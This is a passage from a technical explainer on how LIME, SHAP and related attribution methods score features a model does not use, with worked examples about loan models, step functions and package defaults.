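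The formula gives zero for any feature that the model ignores. The package samples features independently, and each feature contributes its own factor to the weight. Moving an unused feature out of its bin therefore multiplies the numerator and denominator of the weighted average prediction by the same factor, so the average doesn't change and $\beta_j=0$. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* also proves this. The result holds even if the unused feature is strongly correlated with a used one in the training data, because the samples don't reproduce the correlation. The Parzen-window gradient doesn't have this advantage.

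Lemhadri and colleagues write that LIME does not satisfy sparsity, and this is true of any actual run. With a finite number of samples, a feature the model doesn't use is slightly correlated by chance with whatever the surrogate fails to fit, so the regression gives it a nonzero coefficient.

A very small regression shows how this happens. Let $f = x_1^2$, with $x_2$ unused and discretization off, and suppose LIME draws just three samples with equal weights: $(-1,1)$, $(0,-2)$ and $(1,1)$. The outputs are 1, 0 and 1. Ordinary least squares gives

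$$g(x) = \tfrac{2}{3} + 0\cdot x_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}x_2,$$

which fits all three outputs exactly. The unused feature gets a score of ⅓ and the used one gets zero.

With thousands of samples the error is much smaller. Take $f = x_1$ with ten standard normal features, default settings, and a target point whose $x_1$ is in the top quartile. (This and the later calculations assume that samples inside each bin follow the normal distribution too.) The limiting score of $x_1$ is 1.69. The typical score of an unused feature is roughly

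$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{N q(1-q)}},$$

where $s \approx 0.68$ is the typical gap between the model and the surrogate, and $q \approx 0.267$ is the weighted share of samples in the target point's bin. That comes to 0.07 with 500 samples, 0.022 with 5,000 and 0.007 with 50,000. Each tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many queries.

With the default 5,000 samples, unused features score about 1% as much as $x_1$. This noise would almost disappear with discretization off, because the surrogate could then copy $f=x_1$ except for a tiny effect from the ridge penalty. With bins, the surrogate can only distinguish "top quartile" from "not top quartile", and it explains about 55% of the variance even in this simple model. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the surrogate fits the samples, which the package returns as an $R^2$. A low $R^2$ is a reason to expect noisy scores as well as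 a poor approximation.

A 1% error is harmless when the used features are about equally strong, but it matters when one dominates, because the noise grows with the dominant feature's effect. Let $f = 10x_1 + x_2$, with eight unused features, $x_1$ in its top quartile and $x_2$ just above its median. The limiting score of $x_2$ is 0.43, and the noise on every score is about 0.22. In roughly two runs out of five, at least one unused feature outranks $x_2$. The finite-difference gradient gives $(10, 1, 0, \dots, 0)$ in every run, apart from rounding.

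Goldwasser and Hooker note that standard regression formulas can estimate the variance of LIME's coefficients. A user could then treat any score within two standard errors of zero as zero. This would roughly restore sparsity, with false positives for about 5% of unused features, but it would also discard $x_2$ in about half of the runs in the last example. The package returns the coefficients, the intercept, the $R^2$ and the surrogate's prediction, but no standard errors.

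### Features used elsewhere

Default LIME, however, fails local sparsity even with unlimited samples. Suppose the bank model that uses business turnover only for self-employed applicants has ten features, and a fifth of the training applicants are self-employed. When LIME explains a salaried applicant, 19% of the weight goes to self-employed samples. Turnover therefore gets 19% of the score it would have if everyone were self-employed. For a self-employed applicant with turnover in the same bin, it gets 21%, so the two explanations give turnover almost the same importance.

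Narrowing the kernel to a width of 0.3 reduces this problem, cutting turnover's share for the salaried applicant to about 0.1%. But it also makes the weights of nearly all 5,000 samples tiny, because they differ from her in several features. If the other nine features are numerical, the total weight excluding the target point is less than 0.02. The ridge penalty of 1 then outweighs the data and pushes every score close to zero.

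In *Glime*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) attribute LIME's instability on images, where the features are patches of similar pixels, to this mechanism. In their formula, with the package's default kernel width for images of 0.25, an image missing one patch has a weight of $e^{-16}$, or about one ten-millionth. In one example with 16,384 samples, two random seeds gave explanations with a Jaccard index (a measure of overlap from 0 to 1) below 0.4. It isn't clear how far this applies to the package's image explainer, whose documentation lists cosine distance as the default. With that distance in the same formula, an image missing half its patches would have a weight of about 0.25.

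To remedy this, Tan and colleagues build the weights into the sampling by drawing nearby inputs more often and giving all samples equal weight. Their version approaches the same explanation as LIME with far fewer samples.

### Short explanations and sparse ones

LIME's explanations often look sparse because the user asks for only $K$ features. If $K=3$ and the model has ten features, seven of them get a score of exactly zero. But these zeros come from the user's limit, and the three remaining features can still include ones the model doesn't use.

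If the model uses two features and $K=5$, the explanation will normally contain three false discoveries, because the package fills the remaining places with the unused features that fit best. If $K=1$, the explanation will miss a relevant feature. Only $K=2$ allows a perfect answer, and a user with query access can't know that in advance. Even with $K=2$, the explanation for the example $10x_1+x_2$ would pair $x_1$ with an unused feature instead of $x_2$ in about two runs out of five. With the package's default of $K=10$, LIME keeps every feature of a model with ten, and all ten normally get nonzero scores.

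Goldwasser and Hooker use hypothesis tests to check whether the top $K$ features would stay the same with more samples. They adapted an existing method that keeps sampling until each selection is statistically secure, and ran it 50 times on each of 30 inputs from five datasets. They allowed an error rate of 10%, and no input's rate exceeded 6%. However, the method could not verify a top five on the census income and breast cancer datasets. The tests concern only the order of the features, so a stable top five could still include features that the model doesn't use.

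### Linear models and vanishing scores

Garreau and von Luxburg's first analysis covers a simplified LIME that weights samples by their actual distance from the target point instead of by bins, and omits the ridge penalty. They prove that for a linear model the scores approach the partial derivatives, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the feature's bin and the kernel width. They tested this on $f = 10x_1 - 10x_2$ with eight unused features, 10,000 samples and a width of 1. The unused features scored zero up to sampling noise, as predicted. But the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ were about 11.4 and −4.1, although their slopes are equally steep. They conclude that users shouldn't infer much from the size of the coefficients.

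The package's own weights have the same effect. For a linear model, the limit formula reduces to the slope times the difference between the feature's average inside the target point's bin and its average outside. For a standard normal feature, this difference is 1.69 in the top quartile and 0.43 in the quartile just above the median. The lower quartiles have the same values with a minus sign. Suppose $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1$ just above its median and $x_2$ in its top quartile. LIME gives $x_1$ a score of 1.30 and $x_2$ a score of 1.69, so it ranks $x_2$ first even though $x_1$ has three times the slope. LIME still finds both features, so the ranking would not affect a recovery rate that counts how many of the two it finds.

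A relevant feature can also disappear altogether. In the simplified version this happens at a particular kernel width. If the target point has the value $\xi$ for the feature, the bin's midpoint is $c$, and the training data have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the score is zero when the width $\nu$ satisfies

$$\nu^2 = \sigma^2\,\frac{\xi - c}{c - \mu}.$$

At this width, the weighted samples are centred on the middle of the bin, so the feature has the same average inside and outside the bin. Such a width exists only if the right-hand side is positive, meaning that the bin's midpoint lies between the training mean and the target value. For a standard normal feature with a target value of 0.5, the bin runs from 0 to 0.67 and the score is zero at a width of 0.69. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated the effect by changing the width in their experiment from 1 to 0.53, which removed $x_2$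 from the explanation while $x_1$ kept a nonzero score.

With the package's own weights, the width has no effect on the limiting scores of a linear model. The score can still be zero if the average inside the bin equals the average outside. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* points out that this occurs with an odd number of bins. If a symmetric feature has five bins, for example, any target value in the middle bin gets a score of zero, however steep the slope. The default of four bins avoids this for symmetric features. The width does affect the scores of models with interactions. If a feature raises the prediction for some samples and lowers it for others, the weighted effects may cancel at some width.

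### Indicator functions and trees

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* also derives the scores for indicator functions, which equal 1 inside a box-shaped region and 0 outside it. A decision tree is a sum of such functions, one for each leaf, each multiplied by its leaf's prediction. LIME's limiting scores for a sum of functions are the sums of the scores for each function, so the result extends to trees and other models that divide the input space into boxes.

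For a single box, the score of feature $j$ is the product of two numbers. The first is the share of samples in the target point's bin that fall within the box's range for feature $j$, minus the same share for the other bins. The second is the weighted chance that all the other features fall within the box. The score therefore depends on how the box's edges line up with the quartile bins.

Suppose the tree that refuses everyone with an income below 40,000 uses no other feature. The applicant's income of 39,000 falls in the third quartile bin, from 30,000 to 50,000. If half the samples in this bin are above 40,000, the tree's average output there is ½. The tree refuses every sample in the two lower bins and approves every sample in the top bin, so its average output outside the third bin is ⅓. Income therefore gets a score of ½ − ⅓ = ⅙. The positive score implies that an income between 30,000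 and 50,000 counts in the applicant's favour, although her income is the only reason for the refusal.

If only a third of the samples in the bin were above 40,000, the two averages would be equal and income would score zero. In a run with 5,000 samples, income would have a small random score, like all the features the model ignores, even though it is the only feature the model uses.

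## How SHAP scores features

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) measures how much the prediction changes, on average, when a feature's value at the target point replaces a baseline value. The averaging rule comes from game theory. Exact scores computed with a baseline are zero for every feature the model doesn't use, which LIME achieves only with unlimited samples. However, SHAP's original definition does not guarantee zero scores for unused features, and neither do some of the algorithms that compute SHAP scores.

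### The Shapley value

A cooperative game has $d$ players and a value function $v$, where $v(S)$ is the payoff that a group $S$ of players could earn without the others. The Shapley value divides the payoff of the full group $N$ among the players. Player $j$ receives

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the amount that player $j$ adds to the group $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the players in $S$ arrive before $j$ when everyone arrives in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount that $j$ adds on arrival.

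Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, list the four axioms behind the formula:

- The shares add up to the total payoff (efficiency).
- Players who add the same amount to every group get the same share (symmetry).
- A player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing (the dummy player axiom).
- The shares in a sum of two games are the sums of the shares in each (linearity).

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other rule satisfies all four axioms. The dummy player axiom resembles sparsity, but it applies to players in a game. Whether a feature that the model doesn't use gets a score of zero depends on how SHAP turns the model into a game.

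### Turning a model into a game

In SHAP the players are the features, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. Most models need a value for every feature, so something has to stand in for the unknown ones. Sarpong and Commey describe three common choices:

1. *A single baseline.* The unknown features take their values from one reference input $b$, so $v(S) = f(x_{0,S},\, b_{\bar S})$, where $\bar S$ contains the features outside $S$.
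2. *Background data.* The unknown features take their values from each row of a dataset in turn, and $v(S)$ is the average prediction. This is the marginal or interventional value function.
3. *A conditional expectation.* Here $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S = x_{0,S}]$, the average prediction over people who share the applicant's values for the features in $S$. This is also known as the observational value function.

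Suppose an applicant has neither a guarantor nor a permanent job, the bank approves only people with both, and the baseline is someone with both. With no features known, the model's input is the baseline, which it approves, so $v(\varnothing)=1$. Replacing one or both of the baseline's values with the applicant's leads to a refusal, so $v$ is 0 for every other subset. If the guarantor feature is added first, it contributes −1 and the job feature contributes 0. In the other order, these contributions are swapped. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of −½, and the scores sum to −1, the applicant's prediction minus the baseline's.

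The scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline person has a guarantor but no job, the bank refuses every mixture of the two people's features, so both features score zero. With background data in which all four combinations of job and guarantor are equally common, $v(\varnothing)=\tfrac14$ and each feature scores −⅛.

SHAP and integrated gradients can disagree even with the same baseline. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$. SHAP gives each feature ½, because changing either feature alone from its baseline value leaves the output at 0.

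### Why an unused feature scores zero

Suppose the model doesn't use feature $j$, and let $S$ be any set of features without $j$. With a single baseline, the inputs used to compute $v(S\cup\{j\})$ and $v(S)$ differ only in feature $j$, which has its target value in the first and its baseline value in the second. The model gives the same prediction for both, so every difference $v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)$ in the Shapley formula is zero, and therefore $\phi_j$ is zero.

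With background data, the same argument shows that the bracket is zero for each row, so its average is also zero. Both terms in the bracket must use the same rows, just as the two queries in a finite-difference pair must use the same random shift.

The proof works for any background dataset. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that different backgrounds define different target Shapley values, so summarizing the training data by clustering estimates a different quantity from sampling rows at random. The choice of background changes the scores of the features the model uses, but unused features still score zero.

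### Correlated features

The proof fails for the conditional value function. Let $f=x_1$, with $x_2$ unused, and suppose both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. At the target point $(1,1)$,

$$v(\varnothing)=0,\quad v(\{1\})=1,\quad v(\{2\})=0.8,\quad v(\{1,2\})=1.$$

The third value is 0.8 because that is the average $x_1$ among people with $x_2=1$. The unused feature therefore gets

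$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[(0.8-0)+(1-1)\bigr] = 0.4,$$

and $x_1$ gets 0.6. With a baseline of $(0,0)$ the scores are 1 and 0. At the target point $(0,2)$ the conditional scores are −0.8 for $x_1$ and 0.8 for $x_2$, so the unused feature looks as important as the one that determines the output. The dummy player axiom still holds, but $x_2$ is not a dummy player in this game, since knowing it changes the expected prediction.

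Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define SHAP values using the conditional expectation. They then approximate it by assuming that the features are independent, which gives the background-data version. Lemhadri and colleagues write that SHAP satisfies sparsity axiomatically. This is true of the approximation, which most software computes, but not of the original definition.

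*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) argues for the conditional version, saying that no other way of removing features is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. The conditional version also avoids querying the model at impossible inputs, such as a graduation date before a birth date, which the background-data version can create by mixing two people's records. These are good reasons to use it to explain the data, but an explanation of the model has to give $x_2$ a score of zero because the model doesn't use it.

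### Missingness, and used features that score zero

Lundberg and Lee require an explanation to have three properties. One is "missingness", which means that a feature missing from the input gets a score of zero. For example, a word that doesn't occur in a document gets no credit for the document's classification. Missingness depends on which features the input contains, so it differs from sparsity, which is a property of the model. A loan application normally has a value for every feature, so missingness doesn't restrict its explanation.

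Sarpong and Commey give a version for numerical features, in which a feature scores zero if its target value equals its reference value. This holds for SHAP with a single baseline, so SHAP can miss features the model relies on. If the applicant and the baseline person have the same income, for example, income scores zero however heavily the model relies on it. A feature can also score zero when SHAP uses background data. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features the score is $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$, where $w_j$ is the feature's coefficient, so an applicant with exactly average income gets a zero for income.

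A used feature can even score zero for every person in the data. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, construct such a case with data on a ring. A smaller example has two yes-or-no features and only two kinds of people, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, in equal numbers:

| Input $(x_1,x_2)$ | In the data? | Output | Score of $x_1$ |
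|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | yes | 0 | 0 |
| $(1,1)$ | yes | 1 | 0 |
| $(0,1)$ | no | 2 | 0.5 |
| $(1,0)$ | no | 1 | 0.5 |

The model uses $x_1$, since changing it from 0 to 1 at $(0,0)$ raises the output by 1. But $x_1$ scores zero for both kinds of real people, because the outputs at the two inputs that never occur cancel its effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature scores zero at every combination of feature values, including those missing from the data, the model doesn't depend on it anywhere among them. To include the missing combinations, they recommend shuffling each column of the data separately before computing and averaging the scores.

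### Kernel SHAP

The Shapley formula needs $v(S)$ for all $2^d$ subsets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP finds the same scores by a weighted linear regression, which can also run on a sample of subsets. It chooses $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_d$ to minimize

$$\sum_{S\neq\varnothing,N} \pi(S)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)},$$

subject to $\sum_j\phi_j = f(x_0)-v(\varnothing)$. The weight would be infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the regression matches their predictions exactly.

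Kernel SHAP resembles LIME with different weights and no penalty on the coefficients. LIME gives more weight to samples closer to the target point, but Kernel SHAP's weights are symmetric in subset size. With ten features, a subset of size one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a subset of size five has a weight of 1/700. An input that takes nine of its ten values from the baseline therefore counts as much as one that takes nine from the applicant. SHAP is local only in the sense that it explains one prediction, and it can credit features the model doesn't use near the target point.

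The Shapley formula gives an unused feature a score of zero because every term for that feature is zero. Kernel SHAP's regression gives it zero only when the subsets are weighted so that errors cancel across them. Suppose a bank requires three conditions and ignores a fourth feature, and the applicant meets all three while the baseline person meets none. Kernel SHAP gives each condition ⅓ and the fourth feature 0. With equal weights for all subsets, the same regression gives each condition 5/16 and the fourth feature 1/16.

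Users of the R package kernelshap may have run into this problem. R-bloggers' *Permutation SHAP versus Kernel SHAP* (2023) reported that two supposedly exact methods in the package could give an unused feature different scores when the model had interactions between three or more features. The package's release notes, published by ModelOriented, list a later fix to the kernel weights, and the manual on RDocumentation now says the two methods give identical results. The notes don't link the fix to the earlier difference, but wrong weights would produce this pattern.

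### Sampled subsets

When there are too many subsets to evaluate, Kernel SHAP runs the regression on a sample of them, and the errors no longer cancel completely. Let $f=x_1x_2$, with $x_3$ unused, a baseline of $(0,0,0)$ and a target point of $(1,1,1)$. There are six nontrivial subsets (all except the empty set and the full set), and they have equal weights. The regression gives different scores depending on which of them it includes:

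| Subsets in the regression | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ (unused) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| All except $\{1\}$ | ¾ | ⅜ | −⅛ |
| All except $\{1\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Removing a second subset corrects the error because $\{1\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ are complements. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing each sampled subset with its complement gives exact scores for any model whose interactions involve at most two features, once the sample is large enough for the regression to have a unique solution.

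They also derive a general formula for the sampling error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of subsets. The error is zero if $v$ is additive, meaning each feature always adds the same amount. Kernel SHAP therefore gives a linear model's unused features scores of exactly zero, even when it samples subsets. Suppose instead that the bank with three conditions has 20 unused features, making 23 in total. With 2,094 randomly drawn subsets, the formula gives a typical score of about 0.02 for each unused feature, compared with ⅓ for each condition. Pairing each subset with its complement roughly halves this noise.

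Random sampling also wastes queries on duplicate subsets. With 23 features, about 28% of draws fall on the 46 subsets that contain either one feature or all but one. Many programs evaluate each of these subsets once and sample from the rest. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) describes a method that never draws the same subset twice. Neither approach guarantees that an unused feature scores zero if some subsets are left out.

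### Defaults in the SHAP package

The documentation for the SHAP package's Kernel explainer gives a default of $2d+2048$ samples:

| Features | Nontrivial subsets | Default samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,022 | 2,068 |
| 11 | 2,046 | 2,070 |
| 12 | 4,094 | 2,072 |
| 23 | 8,388,606 | 2,094 |

The package can therefore evaluate every subset for models with up to 11 features, but it has to sample subsets for models with more. With 23 features, it evaluates about one subset in 4,000. Each subset requires one query per background row, so one explanation with 100 rows takes about 209,000 queries. With a single baseline, each subset requires one query.

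The package also selects features before the final regression. Since version 0.47.0 it keeps ten by default and gives the others a score of zero. As with LIME's limit of $K$ features, a score of zero doesn't show that the model ignores the feature. If a model with 23 features uses six, up to four unused features can keep small nonzero scores. If it uses 15, at least five used features get zero. If a model uses all of its 11 features, one still gets zero, even though the package can evaluate every subset.

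When earlier versions of SHAP had evaluated less than 20% of the subsets, they selected features by the Akaike information criterion, which weighs fit against the number of features kept. Otherwise they kept every feature. Lemhadri and colleagues ran SHAP with its defaults in 2022, when this rule applied. In their simulations with ten features, SHAP computed exact scores and dropped nothing, so unused features scored zero. Their credit data had 23 features, so SHAP had to both sample subsets and select features. A user who wants to keep every feature today can turn selection off, but unused features in larger models then get small nonzero scores.

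### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values by drawing random orders of the features. For each order, it starts from the baseline, switches the features one at a time to their values in the input being explained, and credits each feature with the resulting change in the prediction. It then averages each feature's credit over the orders.

A feature the model doesn't use scores exactly zero, however few orders the method draws, because switching its value never changes the prediction. Goldwasser and Hooker describe a similar method that draws separate random subsets for each feature and averages the differences $v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)$. This method also gives an unused feature a score of exactly zero, provided both terms use the same background rows.

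If a feature adds a fixed amount regardless of the others, a single order of adding features gives its exact score. Mayer and Wüthrich prove a related "additive recovery" property for permutation sampling when it runs each order both forwards and backwards. Kernel SHAP lacks this property even with paired subsets, so Mayer and Wüthrich recommend permutation sampling.

The documentation for SHAP's Permutation explainer describes this forward and backward scheme. One cycle gives exact SHAP values for models with interactions between at most two features. In the example $f=x_1x_2$, the order 1, 3, 2 gives all the credit to $x_2$, and the reverse order gives it all to $x_1$. Averaging the two gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ ½ each and $x_3$ zero. A cycle takes $2(d+1)$ queries with a single baseline, and the explainer's older interface runs ten cycles by default. For ten features, that makes 220 queries,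 close to the 200 that the finite-difference gradient needs.

Permutation sampling can still miss features. Suppose a bank approves only applicants who meet ten conditions, the applicant meets all of them, and the baseline person meets none. Each condition should score 0.1, but in any one order the last condition to switch gets the full score of 1. After ten cycles, on average about one of the ten conditions has never switched last, so it scores zero. The ranking of the used features can also vary between runs, and Goldwasser and Hooker show that SHAP's top five can change in this way on census income data.

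According to *Permutation explainer*, a tutorial for the SHAP package, permutation sampling is the default for tabular models that have too many features for exact calculation and no specialized method, partly because users don't have to tune the feature selection. A paper that reports "SHAP" results may therefore have used either algorithm, and only permutation sampling guarantees sparsity for models with many features.

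### Exact scores from the model's structure

Some models have a structure that makes exact Shapley values fast to compute. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) computes them without sampling for models that measure similarity between inputs as a product of one-feature similarities. Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, do the same for models that split the prediction into components, each depending on its own subset of the features. A feature's score is the sum of the components that contain it, each divided by the number of features in that component. For $f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+f_{12}(x_1,x_2)$, the score of $x_1$ is $f_1+\tfrac12 f_{12}$. A feature the model doesn't use belongs to no component, so its score is exactly zero.

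TreeSHAP is a much more widely used algorithm of this kind. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced it for decision trees and collections of trees. It took 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction of a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features. The refused applicant can't run it because it needs access to the trees.

Lundberg and colleagues first described a *path-dependent* version of TreeSHAP. To compute $v(S)$, it follows the applicant's branch wherever the tree splits on a feature in $S$. At every other split, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training examples that went each way. This approximates the conditional expectation, but the result depends on how the tree is structured.

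Suppose a tree splits on $x_2$ first and then on $x_1$ in both branches, and its output always equals $x_1$. Both features are 0 or 1. Half the training examples have $x_2=1$, and $x_1$ equals $x_2$ in 80% of all examples. At the target point $(1,1)$,

$$v(\varnothing)=0.5,\quad v(\{1\})=1,\quad v(\{2\})=0.8,\quad v(\{1,2\})=1.$$

TreeSHAP gives $x_1$ a score of 0.35 and $x_2$ 0.15, although changing $x_2$ never changes the output. *Feature Importance in Gradient Boosting Trees with Cross-Validation Feature Selection* (Adler and Painsky, 2021) mentions this weakness, citing Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning.

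A smaller tree that splits only on $x_1$ gives the same output for every input, but its TreeSHAP scores are 0.5 and 0. Path-dependent TreeSHAP therefore gives a score of zero to any feature that appears in no split, but can give a nonzero score to a feature that appears in a split without affecting the output. A single tree would rarely contain the redundant split, because training would normally split first on $x_1$, which predicts the output perfectly by itself. Such a split is more likely in a random forest, where training chooses each split from a random subset of the features.

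The SHAP package can also run TreeSHAP with a background dataset. The value function then averages the model's output over the background rows, and $x_2$ scores zero in both trees.

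## A step and a smooth curve explained by all four methods

The four methods can disagree even about a model that uses only one feature. Let the model output 1 if $x_1$ exceeds 0 and 0 otherwise, regardless of $x_2$, and let the target point have $x_1=0.5$. Some methods and settings give $x_1$ no importance, while others give it full credit for the prediction. A smooth curve produces the same disagreement if it is steep enough.

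### The step

The gradient is zero because the output is 1 everywhere within 0.5 of the target point. The finite-difference estimator of Lemhadri and colleagues also gives zero, since its queries rarely move $x_1$ by more than 0.13.

For simple feature importance, let the closeness region contain every input with an output above 0.5. Lowering $x_1$ by less than 0.5 leaves the output at 1, but lowering it by 0.5, to 0, changes the output to 0. The escape distance of $x_1$ is therefore 0.5, and that of $x_2$ is infinite.

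LIME's score depends on how widely it samples. Take a simplified LIME that draws samples from a normal distribution around the target point, with standard deviation $s$ for each feature, and fits a linear model by least squares. With unlimited samples, the coefficient of $x_1$ is the covariance between $x_1$ and the output, divided by the variance of $x_1$. Write $x_1 = 0.5 + sZ$, where $Z$ is standard normal with density $\varphi$. The output is 1 when $Z > -0.5/s$, so

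$$\text{slope} = \frac{1}{s^2}\int_{-0.5/s}^{\infty} s z\,\varphi(z)\,dz = \frac{\varphi(0.5/s)}{s},$$

because $-\varphi(z)$ is an antiderivative of $z\varphi(z)$. The result is the density of the samples at $x_1=0$, where the jump is. It equals 0.35 for $s=1$ and 0.000015 for $s=0.1$. The score is largest, at 0.48, when $s$ equals the distance to the jump.

With $s=0.1$, only about one sample in 3.5 million lands below zero, so in more than 99.8% of runs with 5,000 samples, every output would be one and both features would score exactly zero. With $s=1$, 5,000 samples are easily enough to detect $x_1$, but they also give $x_2$ a random score of around 0.004.

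The LIME package's default settings give yet another score. If the training data are standard normal, the target point falls in the quartile bin from 0 to 0.67. The average output is 1 inside this bin and ⅓ outside it, so $x_1$ scores ⅔. It would score the same at $x_1=0.01$ or $x_1=0.66$.

For SHAP with a baseline of $x_1=-1$, the value function is

$$v(\varnothing)=0,\quad v(\{1\})=1,\quad v(\{2\})=0,\quad v(\{1,2\})=1.$$

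So $\phi_1 = \tfrac12[(1-0)+(1-0)] = 1$ and $\phi_2 = \tfrac12[(0-0)+(1-1)] = 0$. With a baseline of $x_1=0.2$, all four values are 1 and both features score zero. Standard normal background data would give $x_1$ a score of ½, since the output is 0 for half the rows.

### The logistic curve

If the logistic curve $f(x) = 1/(1+e^{-kx_1})$ replaces the step, the derivative is $k f(x)(1-f(x))$. At $x_1=0.5$ and $k=1$, the output is 0.622 and the derivative is $0.622 \times 0.378 = 0.235$. With $k=100$, the output is only $e^{-50}$ below 1, so the derivative is about $100e^{-50} = 2\times10^{-20}$.

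| Score of $x_1$ | Step | Logistic, $k=1$ | Logistic, $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.235 | $2\times10^{-20}$ |
| Escape distance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear fit, $s=1$ | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Linear fit, $s=0.1$ | 0.000015 | 0.235 | 0.000022 |
| SHAP, baseline $-1$ | 1 | 0.35 | 1 |
| SHAP, baseline 0.2 | 0 | 0.07 | $2\times10^{-9}$ |

The curve with $k=100$ has a derivative everywhere, but its scores are almost the same as the step's because it rises from 1% to 99% between $x_1=-0.046$ and $x_1=0.046$ and is nearly flat elsewhere. The gentle curve varies over several units, so every method detects $x_1$. Whether a method finds the feature depends on whether the output varies over the distance at which the method queries the model, which smoothness alone doesn't guarantee.

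Rounding makes the steep curve even more like a step. The outputs at $x_1=0.4$ and $x_1=0.6$ differ by about $4\times10^{-18}$, and double-precision arithmetic rounds both to 1. The finite-difference estimate is then exactly zero, which counts as a miss in the recovery rate. Lemhadri and colleagues had this problem with a smooth model in their simulations.

For the step function, a score of zero for $x_1$ is a miss only if the neighborhood the user cares about includes the jump. If that neighborhood lies within 0.3 of the target point, local sparsity requires the zero.

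### When LIME and averaged gradients agree

SmoothGrad, a variant of gradient attribution, averages the gradient over random points around the target point. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that with unlimited samples it gives the same scores as a version of LIME that they call C-LIME. If both methods draw points $a$ from a normal distribution centred on the target point, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, both sets of scores equal

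$$\Sigma^{-1}\,\text{cov}(a, f(a)).$$

When the features are independent and have equal variance, this is the covariance divided by that variance, as in the step calculation. The formula comes from ordinary least squares for C-LIME and from Stein's lemma for SmoothGrad. Stein's lemma relates the average derivative of a function of normal variables to a covariance.

Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but Stein's lemma doesn't apply to a function with jumps. On the step, every gradient that SmoothGrad samples is zero, so their average is zero, but C-LIME gives 0.35 with $s=1$. On the logistic curve with $k=100$, both approach 0.35.

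C-LIME approaches it faster than SmoothGrad on the steep curve. The curve has a noticeable slope only in a narrow band around $x_1=0$, so most sampled gradients are nearly zero and a few are as large as 25. With 100 samples and $s=1$, the typical error is about 0.24 for SmoothGrad and about 0.03 for C-LIME. This is consistent with the bounds that Agarwal and colleagues derive for the number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy. The bound for SmoothGrad grows with the square of the model's largest gradient, while the bound for C-LIME doesn't involve the gradient. In their own experiments, however, SmoothGrad converged faster.

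On every differentiable model, SmoothGrad keeps the advantage of giving unused features exactly zero, which C-LIME reaches only in the limit.

The theorem covers C-LIME, but not LIME as most people run it. C-LIME doesn't bin feature values, gives all samples equal weight, centres them on the target point, and neither limits the number of features nor penalizes large coefficients.

### Explanations as local approximations

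Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend this kind of comparison to eight methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. Each one, they show, picks the linear model $g$ that minimizes an average loss over random perturbations $\xi$ of the target point:

$$g^* = \arg\min_g\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

The methods differ in their perturbations and their loss. SmoothGrad adds normally distributed noise and matches the slopes of $f$ and $g$. The plain gradient is its limit as the noise shrinks to zero. C-LIME adds the same noise but matches outputs. LIME and Kernel SHAP match outputs on inputs that switch features between the target value and a reference value, but they weight these inputs differently. Simple feature importance is not one of the eight methods, since it doesn't fit a linear model.

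Switching features on and off leaves gaps between the values tested. With a reference value of 0.2, such a method runs the step model only at $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_1 = 0.2$, so it can't find the jump. Tan and colleagues criticize LIME for images on these grounds, because its samples lie only on the reference's side of the target point and many are far from the target point.

Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d$, the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. They prove this by finding an input where the explanation is wrong by at least $d$ and building a neighbourhood around it. For the step, $d$ is at least ½, because the output jumps by 1 and a linear model can't jump. For example, the explanation "the output is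 always 1" is perfect for positive $x_1$ and wrong by 1 for all other values.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of $d$, and it doesn't show which neighbourhood a user should care about. To narrow the choice of method, Han and colleagues propose that a good method should be able to recover a linear model exactly. For continuous features, gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass this test. LIME and Kernel SHAP fail in the on/off form that Han and colleagues analyse, because they return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. The paper therefore recommends the first three methods for continuous data and on/off methods for yes-or-no data.

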